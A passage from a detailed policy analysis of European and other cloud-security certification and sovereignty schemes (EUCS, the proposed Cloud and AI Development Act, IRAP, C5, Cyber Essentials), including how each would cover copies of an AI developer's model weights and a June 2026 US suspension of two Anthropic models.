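Opponents also argued that the sovereignty requirements would not improve technical security. ENISA's description largely supports them. The two high tiers, CS-EL3 and CS-EL4, had the same assumed attackers and penetration tests. CS-EL4 mainly added conditions on control, so a CS-EL4 service would have been no harder to hack. Supporters can answer that a court order exposes the same files as a successful hack. The Cybersecurity Act requires schemes to protect data against unauthorised access and disclosure throughout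 a service's life, and disclosure to a foreign government might count as unauthorised under European law.

The legal objection is harder to answer. The Cybersecurity Act's recitals say that schemes should be non-discriminatory, and an ownership condition deliberately discriminates between providers. The Commission would also have imposed the condition through an implementing act, without a vote in Parliament, even though it would have affected trade with the United States and the structure of the whole cloud market. Supporters could point to the Act's aim of preventing unauthorised disclosure and to the security exceptions in trade agreements. Eckhardt and Hoffmann think the requirements have some economic and political benefits but are legally problematic. They recommend that the EU amend the Cybersecurity Act, NIS 2 and its procurement rules, and issue guidelines on "sovereign" cloud services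 in the meantime.

Both sides were right about different things. A provider's nationality affects who can compel it to disclose data, so a ministry has good reason to ask about it. But the ministry can learn little from it about the provider's defences against hackers, and a certificate that combined the two would have hidden the difference. CS-EL4 would have required both strong security and European ownership, so a US company could not have obtained it however good its security was.

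### The revision of January 2026

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act. Under the proposal, certification schemes would address only technical risks, according to Cullen International, and would remain voluntary unless another law made them compulsory. An EUCS certificate could then no longer depend on the nationality of the provider's owners.

Other rules would cover non-technical risks. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) describes a new framework for supply chains in critical infrastructure. It would identify countries that pose cybersecurity concerns and "high-risk suppliers" established in those countries or controlled from them. The Cloud and AI Development Act, with its four Union assurance levels, would be the main law governing sovereignty in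 public-sector cloud services.

The separation between technical certification and sovereignty requirements is not complete. According to a European Commission Q&A, assessment bodies would not be able to certify 5G products from high-risk suppliers. A supplier's nationality could thus keep it from getting a certificate, even though the certificate would concern only technical security. Eurosmart (2026), a trade association for the digital security industry, notes that certification and sovereignty assessments have different objectives but often use the same technical and organisational evidence, and wants providers to be able to reuse it. For example, a provider that has documented its data centres for EUCS could submit the same documents in a sovereignty assessment.

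The Commission also wants to speed up certification schemes. The R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Score* reported that only one of the three schemes the EU first proposed, the one for basic ICT products, had been approved. In future, ENISA would normally have one year to draft a scheme and would then be responsible for maintaining it. The deadline would not have prevented the delay to EUCS, because ENISA published its first draft just over 12 months after the request and the political dispute came later. Removing ownership requirements from the scheme is more likely to help than a deadline.

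Industry groups broadly welcome a technical approach. In *Cybersecurity Act 2*, German industry calls the present process "impractical, slow, bureaucratic and costly" and asks for schemes that are technically defined and voluntary. The technology trade group DIGITALEUROPE sees the supply chain framework as a positive step but worries about its reach. Its *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026) asks for a clearer, more predictable procedure that involves the companies affected.

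### Where the revision and EUCS stand in late 2026

Member states have been discussing the proposal since January. According to the Council of the European Union's progress report of 22 May, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), they generally welcomed the changes to certification and the decision to keep it voluntary, but wanted a larger role in making schemes and questioned some of the deadlines. They were more concerned about the supply chain framework, particularly the method for identifying high-risk suppliers. Several governments also asked the Council's lawyers whether the EU had chosen the right legal basis.

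The legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows measures to make the internal market work. This raises a similar question to the one about EUCS, which is whether the EU can use its powers over trade between member states to decide which foreign companies are a security risk. This time, however, Parliament and the Council would decide together through ordinary legislation.

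The Cypriot presidency of the Council planned to present a compromise text on certification in early June and left the rest to the Irish presidency, which began in July. In Parliament, the industry committee is in charge, with the Czech Green Markéta Gregorová as lead lawmaker. In August she was still setting out her priorities, which included stronger certification and greater involvement of member states, according to *Supply chains, certification key to EU cyber law overhaul, lead lawmaker says* (Tar, 2026). By early December the Council and Parliament appeared not to have announced an agreement.

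The Commission and ENISA do not appear to have announced that work on EUCS has restarted. The Commission has said that the revised Cybersecurity Act and the Cloud and AI Development Act will fill the gaps on sovereignty, and that EUCS can then reach "a successful conclusion". Both laws are still proposals. The European Parliament notes in its November briefing that critics of the Cloud and AI Development Act, most of them from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Opponents of CS-EL4 made the same objection. France also has a reason to wait, because a purely technical EUCS could displace SecNumCloud before any EU sovereignty rules are in force.

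### Whether any draft protected a provider's own models

The sovereignty requirements in the May 2023 draft would have done little to protect an AI developer's own model weights. Annex J names customer data, account data such as names and addresses, and "derived data", such as logs of who used the service. ENISA's glossary has another category, cloud service provider data, for data that the provider controls and that is specific to operating the service. Weights on an inference machine might fit this category, although ENISA's examples are administrative, such as failure rates and operating costs. Annex J does not require cloud service provider data to be kept in the EU or out of the reach of foreign courts.

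CS-EL4 would have required the machines that process the case files to be in the EU, so the copies of the weights on those machines would have been there too. But the developer could still have kept its checkpoints outside the EU.

The rules on suppliers would have given some protection to weights on the inference machines. An outside company's technician who connected to one of these machines would have had to be vetted and located in the EU, or be supervised by a vetted employee there who could block individual actions in real time. This requirement was meant to protect the ministry's files, but the supervisor could also have stopped the technician from copying the model. ENISA removed it along with the rest of Annex J in 2024, so the weights would have this protection only if another control provided it.

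The general security rules cover more than Annex J. ENISA defines information security as preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, whereas BSI limits its definition in C5 to customers' information. ENISA's definition of an incident includes events that can harm an organisation's assets, which would cover the theft of weights from the chatbot's servers. However, the assessment is limited to the cloud service as described and the processes and components behind it. It includes the development process at every level, so an assessor might examine how the developer trained the chatbot's model. An unreleased model on a separate research cluster is not part of the service, and neither the 2023 definitions nor the 2024 changes bring it into scope.

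A developer that rented its training cluster would have been in a much better position, because its checkpoints would have been customer data, as under the UK's principles. CS-EL4 was expressly meant for data whose exposure could harm intellectual property, and ENISA's examples included trade secrets. If the developer had chosen a CS-EL4 cloud, everything in Annex J would have applied to the weights, including the protection against foreign court orders. That protection matters because a government could try to compel the cloud company to hand over a model instead of stealing it. However, nothing in EUCS obliges a developer to choose a CS-EL4 cloud.

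ENISA's draft also allows "extension profiles", which add requirements to EUCS for a particular security problem. Companies, industry associations and public authorities can write them. A profile for AI services could require a developer to encrypt weights and restrict who can copy them. But it would cover only the certified cloud service, so a developer could leave out a research cluster that the service does not use. The Commission's planned certificates for whole organisations might avoid this limit.

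## Sovereignty levels in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, would rate the sovereignty of cloud services and leave technical security to EUCS. Much of the Act concerns data centres, research and joint purchasing. Its sovereignty rules would set four Union assurance levels and, with a few exceptions, require public bodies in the EU to use cloud services that have reached at least the lowest level.

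In its proposal, the Commission justifies the Act by noting that EU companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. It also raises concerns about foreign access to data and interrupted services, the same concerns that drove the dispute over EUCS.

### The four levels

The table summarises the criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The levels are cumulative, so a service at level 3 must also satisfy levels 1 and 2.

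| Subject | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of establishment | Provider in the EU | Provider and subcontractors in the EU | As level 2 | As level 2 |
| Infrastructure and assets | In the EU, unless the public body requires otherwise | In the EU | In the EU | In the EU |
| Customer data | In the EU, unless the public body requires otherwise | As level 1 | As level 1 | Sensitive data stays in the EU without exception |
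| Staff | No general rule | In the EU; EU citizens if the public body asks | EU citizens in the EU, with security clearance where appropriate | As level 3 |
| Technical support | May come from outside the EU, with safeguards | Only from within the EU | Only from EU residents, and not from foreign-controlled contractors | As level 3 |
| Third-country control | Allowed | Allowed if safeguards prevent interference | Allowed only if the Commission has recognised the country | Not allowed |
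| Software supply chain | No general rule | List of components; source-code audits and a migration plan for foreign software | As level 2 | Also no foreign control over how the software develops |
| Cybersecurity | State-of-the-art standards | EUCS certificate, substantial | EUCS certificate, substantial | EUCS certificate, high |

Third-country control means decisive influence over a provider by a state or company outside the EU. Auditors would check for it by examining every owner with at least 5% of the capital or votes, as well as vetoes, loans and long-term supply contracts that give an outsider similar power. The 5% threshold triggers scrutiny but does not cap foreign shareholdings.

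Even at level 1, foreign-controlled providers must also show that their home country does not require them to report software vulnerabilities to its authorities before anyone is known to have exploited the flaws. A government that received such reports could use the flaws for its own attacks.

The supply-chain rules apply only to software. Annex II places hardware "outside of the scope", yet Annex III counts hardware among a provider's assets and has auditors check where the servers are. The two passages are compatible if the exclusion covers the hardware's origin but not its location. A level 4 service could then run on American chips, as long as they were in a European data centre.

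### The missing certificate, C5 and C3A

Levels 2 to 4 depend on an EUCS certificate that no provider can yet obtain. In the meantime, the Commission would accept a certificate under a national scheme, such as France's SecNumCloud, or one based on CEN/TS 18026, the technical specification that contains most of the EUCS controls. Where a country has no scheme, the provider would have to show that it follows the highest cybersecurity standards available.

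Germany's C5 does not fit this list well, because Annex III refers to a certificate from a national authority and a C5 report is not such a certificate. A provider could still offer a C5 report as evidence of high standards, but the Commission has not said whether that would be enough.

BSI published its sovereignty criteria, C3A, in April 2026, about two months before the Commission's proposal. C3A relies on C5:2026 for technical security, much as the Union assurance levels rely on EUCS. The main difference is that the Act would apply to public buyers across the EU, whereas BSI cannot set purchasing conditions for other member states. The Commission argues that national approaches to sovereignty could fragment the single market, so it presumably wants the Union levels to take over much of the role of catalogues like C3A.

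### How risk assessments assign levels

Member states and EU institutions would decide which activities need more than level 1. Within a year of the Act's entry into force, and every two years after that, they would have to identify public activities that use cloud services and help preserve public order. These could be in sectors covered by the NIS 2 Directive, such as energy and health, or in areas such as defence, justice, policing and border control.

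They would then assign each activity to level 2, 3 or 4. They would have to consider how sensitive the data is, and what would happen if a foreign state obtained it or the service stopped. The government would probably choose level 2 or higher for the ministry's chatbot if the case files concerned criminal investigations, but level 1 would probably be enough if they concerned parking permits.

The Commission would set the method for these assessments and review the results. If it considered a level inappropriate, it could impose another. This would make it harder for a government to choose a low level just to keep its existing supplier. A public body that had to change provider would have up to 12 months to move.

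Buyers could depart from the required level in exceptional cases: if no recognised service met their needs, if a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. Under the first exception, a ministry might argue that no recognised chatbot was as capable as the one it wanted, although it could not write the tender so narrowly that only one product qualified.

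According to an article on Mondaq by the law firm William Fry, the Commission's working assumption is that about 70% of existing public-sector workloads would need level 1 (the lowest), about 20% level 2 and about 1% level 4. That leaves a little under 10% for level 3.

### Audits and recognition

At level 1, providers assess themselves and publish a statement of conformity. A national authority checks the evidence, except that small and medium-sized companies get automatic recognition.

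At the higher levels, the provider hires an independent auditing organisation, whose fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must not sell the provider related non-audit services in the 12 months before or after the audit. It gives a positive or negative opinion, so the result is clearer than that of an IRAP assessment. An auditor must review a positive opinion every year.

The provider then sends the audit report and all the evidence to the authority in the country of its main establishment. The authority has 60 days to assess them, though it can pause this period to ask for more information. If it intends to recognise the service, authorities in the other member states have another 60 days to object, and the Commission can settle any dispute. Recognition applies throughout the EU, and the service goes into a public register.

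The provider would choose and pay the auditor, as it does under IRAP and C5, but a national authority would then re-examine the evidence, and authorities in other countries could challenge a lenient decision.

### The suspension of two US models in June 2026

Nine days after the Commission published the proposal, the US government showed that it could suddenly interrupt a service. The AI developer Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received an export control directive at 5:21pm Eastern Time on 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

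Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because, according to William Fry, it could not identify users' nationality in real time. Its other models remained available.

The government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but it disputed how serious the problem was. The demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that access would begin to return on 1 July.

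The episode is strong evidence for one of the Commission's concerns. European customers lost a service overnight because of a decision in Washington that they could not challenge. It is weaker evidence of hostility to Europe, since American customers lost access too, and it does not show that the US government wanted anyone's data.

The levels would not necessarily have prevented the interruption. Level 1 does not require a provider to withstand an order from a foreign government. Level 2 does, but a provider could meet that requirement only by keeping the model running in Europe against the wishes of the US government or by quickly switching to another model.

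The suspension would also make it harder for US-controlled companies to reach level 3. The Commission can recognise a foreign country for that level only if the country has no measures to compel a provider to disrupt its service. The June directive appears to be such a measure. Other conditions include an EU decision that the country's data protection is adequate and a market open to EU cloud services.

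### Whether weights are software or assets

The annexes never mention model weights, so whether the sovereignty rules apply to them is a matter of inference from the definitions.

The chatbot is clearly a cloud service under the proposal, because customers get on-demand access to an AI system that someone else hosts. The model behind it may not be covered. A recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding, limits the service to the "delivery and making available" of the AI system and excludes the system itself "and its underlying model". On this reading, the model is like a film on a streaming platform, where the rules apply to the platform but not to the film.

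**Software** has the same meaning in the proposal as in the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, which defines it as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code. The more natural reading is that the program running the model is software and the weights, which are numbers the program reads, are not. The Commission's wording suggests that it sees a difference, since one article refers to "software, models or other technology" and another lists software and AI systems as separate things to buy. One could still argue that weights are software because they determine the chatbot's behaviour just as code does.

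**Assets** is a broader term. Annex III defines assets as hardware and software, but its examples include cryptographic materials that enable the service. Like model weights, an encryption key is a string of numbers and not a program, so an auditor could reasonably put the weights in the same category. Auditors should also consider whether losing an asset would stop the service, and the chatbot cannot work without its weights. An inference server is certainly an asset, and the copy of the weights on it arguably is too, although the recital on the underlying model suggests otherwise.

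Old checkpoints and unreleased models are not assets on either reading if the service does not use them. If a copy does count as an asset, the main requirement is that it be in the EU. The level 2 rules against foreign access protect customer data and do not require the developer to keep its own model secret.

Whether model weights count as software would matter most at level 4, where no foreign company may control the design or maintenance of a software component. If they did, a European cloud company could not offer an American developer's model at that level. Otherwise it might be able to, provided the code running the model met the rules and the developer was not a subcontractor.

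**Customer data** covers less under the Act than in the other schemes, because Annex III defines a customer as a public sector body that has a contract for the cloud service. When an AI developer rents a training cluster, its weights are customer data under the UK principles and would have been under EUCS. They would not be under the Act, because the developer is a private company. If a ministry trained its own model on a recognised cloud service, the rules on customer data would protect the weights, because the ministry would have produced them by using the service.

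### A US developer at level 2

Suppose an American company develops the case-file chatbot and wants to offer it at level 2. The model is closed, meaning the company does not publish its weights. The analysis below is again an inference from the proposal, since the Commission has not published an example of this kind.

The developer first needs a European company to provide the service. Auditors would look for real offices, permanent staff and accounting functions in the EU, so a registered address alone would not be enough. The American parent could still own the company but would have to accept strict limits on its influence over it.

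**Location.** The servers that process the case files must be in the EU, so the copies of the weights on them must be there too, whether or not the weights count as an asset. Auditors also ask for the location of backup and disaster-recovery storage, so any spare copies that support the service would probably have to be in the EU as well. This would change little for a developer that already runs its models in European data centres, but for one that serves Europe from the United States, it would create a new place from which someone could steal the weights.

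The developer could keep its training cluster and older checkpoints in the United States, but one item of audit evidence, read literally, might require it to build the model in Europe. Annex III lists records showing that "the build, test and release locations are in the EU". This item appears under the rule on training with usage data, and the list of evidence is only indicative, so an auditor could apply it only to systems that handle the ministry's data.

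**Staff.** Everyone who runs the service must work in the EU, and administrators must connect through systems there. The developer's American engineers could not log in to the European servers, so a thief who stole one of their passwords would find it harder to reach the weights stored there. But a separate European team would need access, which could increase the number of people able to copy the weights.

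The ministry could also require this team to consist of EU citizens. Under the June directive, EU citizens without US nationality could not have used Fable 5 or Mythos 5. If the US government issued a similar order about the chatbot's model, the European team would have to violate the order to keep the service running.

**Continuity.** The developer must prevent a foreign state or company from disrupting the service. Its auditor would look for evidence that the European company is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a request to disrupt it. The most direct solution would be to give the European company a copy of the weights that the American parent could not delete or disable. Many developers would be reluctant to do this because they would lose control of a valuable copy and could no longer withdraw the model themselves if they found it was dangerous.

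Alternatively, the developer could set up an openly available model that the European company could switch to within hours. The rules on foreign software already require a migration plan and tests of alternatives. The ministry would keep its chatbot, though probably a less capable one, and the parent could keep control of its own weights. It is unclear whether an auditor would accept this, because level 2 also requires the provider to prevent a foreign state from degrading the quality of the service.

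**Source-code audits.** Security-relevant software from a foreign manufacturer must undergo a source-code audit. For the chatbot, this would probably include the program that loads the weights and answers requests. Auditors would learn how the developer protects the weights, but they would not need a copy of them, because they can read the code without running the model. If an auditor treated the weights as software, it could ask for all the technical material needed to evaluate them, and its staff might gain access to the model.

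The separate requirement for "reasonable access to the code" applies only at level 3, to providers controlled from a country the Commission has recognised. The annex does not specify who would have this access or whether "code" includes weights.

The way evidence circulates is a greater concern. A provider must send its national authority everything it gave the auditor, and that authority must pass it on to its counterparts in the other member states. If the developer gave the auditor source code or weights, copies could reach more than two dozen authorities. Auditors have a duty of confidentiality, but the audit rules do not set a security standard for storing a model. A careful developer would let auditors inspect code and weights on its own premises and give them only documents to take away.

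**Training on usage data.** The developer may not use data from the ministry's use of the chatbot to train an AI system that a foreign company operates. The European subsidiary does not count as a foreign company, so this rule alone would allow training a system that the subsidiary operates. Annex III mostly prevents this by calling for a contract that rules out using the data for any model improvement. Like its counterparts in the UK and Australia, the rule protects the ministry's information, not the weights.

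Most of Level 2's effects on the security of the weights would therefore be unintended. The limits on remote access would help, but a European copy of the weights, a second operations team and more auditors could each add to the risk. The EUCS certificate would add general security controls for the servers behind the service.

### Arguments about the levels

CCIA, a trade association that represents large technology companies, considers the proposal discriminatory. Opponents of CS-EL4 made the same objection to the EUCS draft. The objection has some merit. William Fry notes that which obligations a provider can meet depends more on its ownership and home jurisdiction than on its engineering. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, has conceded that US companies would find it very hard to reach the highest levels while the CLOUD Act remains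 in force.

The Commission replies that international procurement rules allow restrictions necessary to protect public order, and that most public services would not need the highest levels. This defence is stronger than the one available for the ownership rules in EUCS, because governments would have to link each restriction to a particular activity, and the European Parliament would vote on the law. The strength of the defence depends on how broadly governments interpret public order. If they assigned most hospitals and schools to level 3, they would find it hard to argue that the restriction was necessary.

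The proposal also favours European suppliers in a way that has less to do with security. In tenders for innovative cloud services and AI systems, buyers would have to give credit for contributions to Europe's technology industry. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, which could decide a close contest.

Other critics think the proposal would change too little. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the policy organisation Open Future, Warso and Irion (2026) argue that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build an open European alternative. They object to the Commission treating dependence on foreign providers as an information security risk, and criticise the "public order" threshold. Their argument has some support, because US-controlled providers could still qualify for Level 2 and keep much of the more sensitive work.

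Supporters can reply that level 2 requires those providers to prevent foreign access and disruption, which goes well beyond storing data in Europe. The dispute is about what auditors would accept as prevention. Few US-controlled companies could pass if auditors required a provider to be unable to obey a US order. Many could pass if auditors accepted contracts and internal procedures, but a court order might still override those promises. The Commission writes that the "sovereign" versions of cloud services now on sale do not solve the problem of foreign laws. It has not explained how an American-owned level 2 service would be fundamentally different.

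A joint venture may offer US companies another route. Annex III notes that a venture between a European and a foreign company can qualify, apparently at level 3. William Fry gives the example of S3NS, a subsidiary of the French company Thales that partners with Google. An AI developer using such a venture would probably place its weights on servers that a European partner controls.

In its position paper, Connect Europe (2026), the association of European telecoms operators, supports the general approach and welcomes common sovereignty criteria, but wants them to be proportionate and to avoid duplicating other EU laws. Its members have a commercial interest in the outcome, since they could take public contracts away from American cloud companies.

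### Progress by December 2026

The European Parliament and the Council have equal power over the proposal and must agree on a final text. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, has been preparing an opinion on it. In November, members of the European Parliament said that the Act should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European industry compete, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

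William Fry considers adoption before 2027 unlikely. The Act would apply one year after entering into force, so public bodies would probably not have to follow the purchasing rules before 2028.

The text also needs corrections. For example, the criteria for level 3 cite the wrong article for the recognition of foreign countries. While correcting the text, the negotiators could also settle whether a model's weights count as software or as an asset. If they did not, the Commission could do so later by amending the annexes, unless Parliament or the Council objected.

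## Which copies of a model's weights each scheme covers

The Cloud and AI Development Act would cover only the copies of a model's weights that a recognised service uses, even if the EU's negotiators decided that weights are an asset. Most of the security schemes have a similar limit, so copies of the same model can receive very different scrutiny. The developer of the case-file chatbot keeps its model's weights in at least five kinds of place, and which scheme applies and which company an assessor visits depend on the place.

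### Five places

The developer keeps copies of the model's weights for research on the training cluster, in checkpoint storage, and on researchers' machines and in their accounts. It keeps another copy on the systems that serve its direct customers. It also gives a copy to a large cloud provider, which runs the model in a region that assessors have examined and sells access to the provider's own customers.

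The table applies each scheme's scope rules to these places, assuming that the developer did not train the model on government data and that the live chatbot does not depend on the research systems.

| Place | UK principles | Cyber Essentials | IRAP | C5 | Draft EUCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | No, because it holds no customer data | Yes, if the developer certifies its whole organisation | Only if the assessor puts it inside the boundary | Normally no, unless the developer describes training as part of developing the service | Possibly for the chatbot's own model, because the draft includes the development process |
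| Checkpoint storage | No, for the same reason | Yes, on the same condition | Only if the assessor puts it inside the boundary | No, because the service works without it | No, for the same reason |
| Researchers' machines and accounts | Only for staff who can affect the service | Yes, on the same condition, but not contractors' own devices | Only if staff administer the service from them | Only for staff with privileged access to the service | Only for staff who develop or run the service |
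| Developer's serving systems | Yes, if the buyer asks | Yes, if the certificate includes the unit that runs them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy at the cloud provider | Yes, if the buyer asks the provider | Depends on the provider's own certificate | Yes, in the provider's assessment | Yes, in the provider's report | Yes, under the provider's certificate |

"Yes" means that someone would examine the system that holds the weights, usually because customer data passes through it, but not necessarily that they would check how the company protects the weights. The EUCS column is hypothetical because no provider can get a certificate yet.

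Cyber Essentials is the only scheme that would routinely cover the three research places, provided that the developer certifies its whole organisation.

A developer that rents its training cluster gets some additional assurance from the cloud company. AWS's lists of services assessed under IRAP and C5 both include EC2 (rented machines), S3 (bulk storage) and SageMaker AI, which customers can use to train models. But the C5 report covers only some locations. Jioshvili's *AWS achieves 2025 C5 Type 2 attestation report* lists eight regions in Europe and one in Singapore. The C5 report would therefore cover the infrastructure a developer used for training in Frankfurt but not in the United States, even if AWS ran both sites the same way.

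In either location, the auditor checks only the security controls that AWS is responsible for. If the developer let every employee download checkpoints from its S3 storage, the auditor would have no reason to record a deviation, because AWS would have done nothing wrong.

### Buying from the developer

If the ministry buys the chatbot through the developer's own interface, the developer runs the inference machines. A scheme can then cover those machines only by assessing the developer, or at least the part of it that runs the service. An assessor would look at the copy of the weights on those machines and at the engineers who can access it. The other copies could remain outside the assessment.

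AI companies do go through such assessments. *H2O.ai completes IRAP assessment at PROTECTED level* (2026) announced in September that an assessor had examined the company's H2O AI Cloud against the March 2026 edition of Australia's *Information security manual* (ISM). That edition already included the control on verifying the source and integrity of weights. But the announcement describes an assessment of a cloud product, not of the whole company.

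An assessment can be narrower still and cover only one instance of a product. 6clicks, which sells compliance software, reported that its IRAP assessment covered only its Australian government instance, which it runs in Microsoft's Canberra region and keeps logically separate from its commercial offerings. If an AI developer did the same, the assessor would examine the government copy of the weights but not the copy that serves other customers.

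The ISM's AI controls do not widen the boundary. IRAP assessor Gaurav Vikash explains that an assessor marks these controls as not applicable if there is no AI feature inside the boundary.

The company that bills the customer may not run the machines. In May 2026, AWS launched Claude Platform on AWS, which customers access and pay for through their AWS accounts (AWS 2026). But Anthropic operates the platform and processes customer data outside AWS's security boundary. According to the AWS product page, Anthropic also chooses the location.

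A German ministry's choice of Frankfurt as its AWS region would not determine where the model runs, though the ministry could easily assume that it did. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, customers can have inference run either in the United States or in any data centre that Anthropic operates worldwide. AWS's C5 report might be accurate and still not cover how Anthropic runs the machines that hold the weights.

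### Buying through a cloud platform

The ministry could instead use the model through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models from several developers, where AWS operates the inference machines. The developer supplies a copy of the model, which AWS then protects. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS keeps a dedicated deployment account for each developer inside AWS's own network, which the developer cannot access.

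An Australian department can complete the whole approval process without an assessor ever visiting the developer:

1. The department finds Bedrock on AWS's list of services assessed at PROTECTED.
2. It obtains AWS's IRAP report and reads about the service's strengths and weaknesses.
3. Its own IRAP assessor checks how the department has set up accounts, logs and encryption keys.
4. Its authorising officer accepts the remaining risks.

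The assessment covered the service around the copy in Bedrock, but not the developer's training cluster, checkpoints, research accounts or own serving systems. This gap does not put the department in breach of any rule.

German buyers can rely on AWS in much the same way. Its C5 Type 2 report addresses both the basic and additional criteria and covers 183 services, including Bedrock. A hospital using a model on Bedrock in Frankfurt would present AWS's attestation for the service that processes its patient records. In France, the cloud company OUTSCALE offers two models from the French developer Mistral in its own environment, which has been assessed as meeting SecNumCloud, the national scheme.

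*Amazon Bedrock*, guidance from the UK's environment department (Defra), is an example of a public buyer reasoning this way. It treats AWS's Cyber Essentials Plus certificate and alignment with the cloud security principles as applying to Bedrock. It mentions that each model may have its own licence terms, but lists no security certificates for the companies that trained the models.

This is a sensible way to protect the ministry's files. AWS does not share prompts or answers with the developer, so a break-in at the developer would not expose them. The developer's security still matters if someone could alter the weights before AWS received them. The ISM's control on source and integrity addresses that risk, but the ISM edition used for AWS's latest assessment appears to predate the control. Chang (2026, *2026 Phase 1a IRAP report is now available on AWS Artifact*) reported that an assessor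 finished the assessment in June 2026 and that the accompanying documents follow the September 2025 edition. Under the 24-month rule, agencies could rely on the assessment until as late as mid-2028.

Buyers also need to check how they get the model. AWS lists Bedrock as a service without naming the models on it, and both the IRAP and C5 lists exclude Bedrock Marketplace, a separate catalogue. Two models could therefore have different coverage even if a caseworker would use them in the same way.

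Anthropic recommends Bedrock to customers in regulated industries that need certain US government or health-care approvals, or that want AWS to be the only company processing their data. These customers would have some of the strongest reasons to demand an assessment of Anthropic's own systems, so Anthropic faces less pressure to arrange one if they buy from AWS instead.

On Microsoft's Foundry platform, who runs a model depends on who developed it. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models as part of Azure, its cloud service, with Azure's compliance offerings. For Claude, a customer can choose machines in Azure, but Anthropic still operates the inference, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Azure's IRAP assessment may therefore cover the building and the hardware but not the people who run Claude. A buyer would have to check the assessment report to see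 whether it includes them.

InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) collected European reactions in July. Claude had no European data zone on Foundry at the time, and an endpoint in Sweden could send requests to machines elsewhere. One practitioner said that a large Dutch bank had banned Anthropic's models on Foundry for this reason. Another expected German companies to approve OpenAI's models more easily because they are native to Azure. These are social media comments, so they do not show how common such decisions are. The complaints InfoQ quotes are about data, jurisdiction and capacity, not whether Anthropic could protect its weights from theft.

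### Installing the model on government premises

The ministry could also run the model on its own servers. Mistral describes customers that combine infrastructure they manage with capacity that Mistral operates, and Defra notes that departments can run some models in their own data centres. In that case, the developer delivers the weights to the ministry, which has to guard them.

Most of the cloud schemes do not apply to a copy of the weights on a server at a ministry's own premises. The UK principles, C5 and EUCS are for cloud services, and such a server is not normally one. An Australian department would still need an authorising officer to accept the system's risks before using it for government information. In the UK, Cyber Essentials would cover the server if the ministry certified its whole organisation.

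The UK's purchasing rule might still apply to the developer, because it also covers systems designed to store or process OFFICIAL data. A chatbot for summarising case files seems to fit that description wherever it runs, so the developer may need Cyber Essentials or equivalent evidence. A ministry that bought the same model through Bedrock would normally ask AWS for the certificate instead.

On-premises installation also leaves the weights with a ministry that would lose little if someone copied them. A careful developer would therefore add conditions to the licence, such as limits on who may copy the files and a duty to report theft. These conditions would be unnecessary for an openly published model, which anyone can already download.

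### What the companies' public documents cover

The table below records what six companies' public pages show about the three schemes that already produce certificates or reports. A company may hold a certificate that its pages do not list.

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, lists ten products and the audit programmes that cover each. The programmes for business products are SOC 2, under which an auditor reports on a service provider's controls, and two ISO standards, one for information security and one for privacy. The two government products come under FedRAMP, the US federal programme for authorising cloud services, and TX-RAMP, its Texas counterpart. The document does not list IRAP, C5 or Cyber Essentials for any product.

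Anthropic lists SOC 2, ISO 27001 (a security standard) and ISO 42001 (an AI management standard) for its commercial products. Mistral's *Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification?* mentions SOC 2, ISO 27001 and the privacy extension to ISO 27001. Neither company's page lists any of the three government schemes.

Google is the exception among the developers of leading models, because C5 auditors have examined services that it sells using its own model, Gemini. In April 2025 it announced that the Gemini app and the Gemini features in its office software were "C5 certified", although a C5 audit produces an attestation rather than a certificate (Google, 2025). Google Cloud also lists the 2020 edition of C5, but not IRAP, for Gemini for Google Cloud, a set of assistants for its cloud customers.

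| Company | IRAP | C5 | Cyber Essentials | Training or research systems named in the public scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | None |
| Anthropic | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | None |
| Google | Google Cloud, according to an older press report | Gemini app, Gemini in Workspace, Gemini for Google Cloud | Not listed | None |
| Microsoft | Azure, Dynamics 365 and Microsoft 365, up to PROTECTED | Not mentioned in its IRAP announcement | Not mentioned there | None |
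| Amazon | 167 services at PROTECTED, including Bedrock | 183 services, including Bedrock | Cyber Essentials Plus, according to Defra | Only services that customers can use for training |
| Mistral | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |

The older report on Google, ITPro's *Google adds new compliance and security certifications for Google Cloud*, describes the company as certified through IRAP but does not establish that Google has an assessment recent enough for an agency to use in 2026.

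Amazon's entry in the last column refers to SageMaker AI, which is in scope because customers use it to train their own models. A buyer cannot tell from this entry whether the assessors examined the clusters on which Amazon trains its own models.

Direct sales to government do lead some developers to seek assessments. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that it had obtained FedRAMP authorisation at the Moderate level for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which other companies' software uses to access its models. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) describes Claude for Enterprise as managed software that staff reach through a browser, a desktop program or a command line. Both approvals are for products that government staff would use, and neither description mentions the systems that produced the model.

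### What the confidential reports might add

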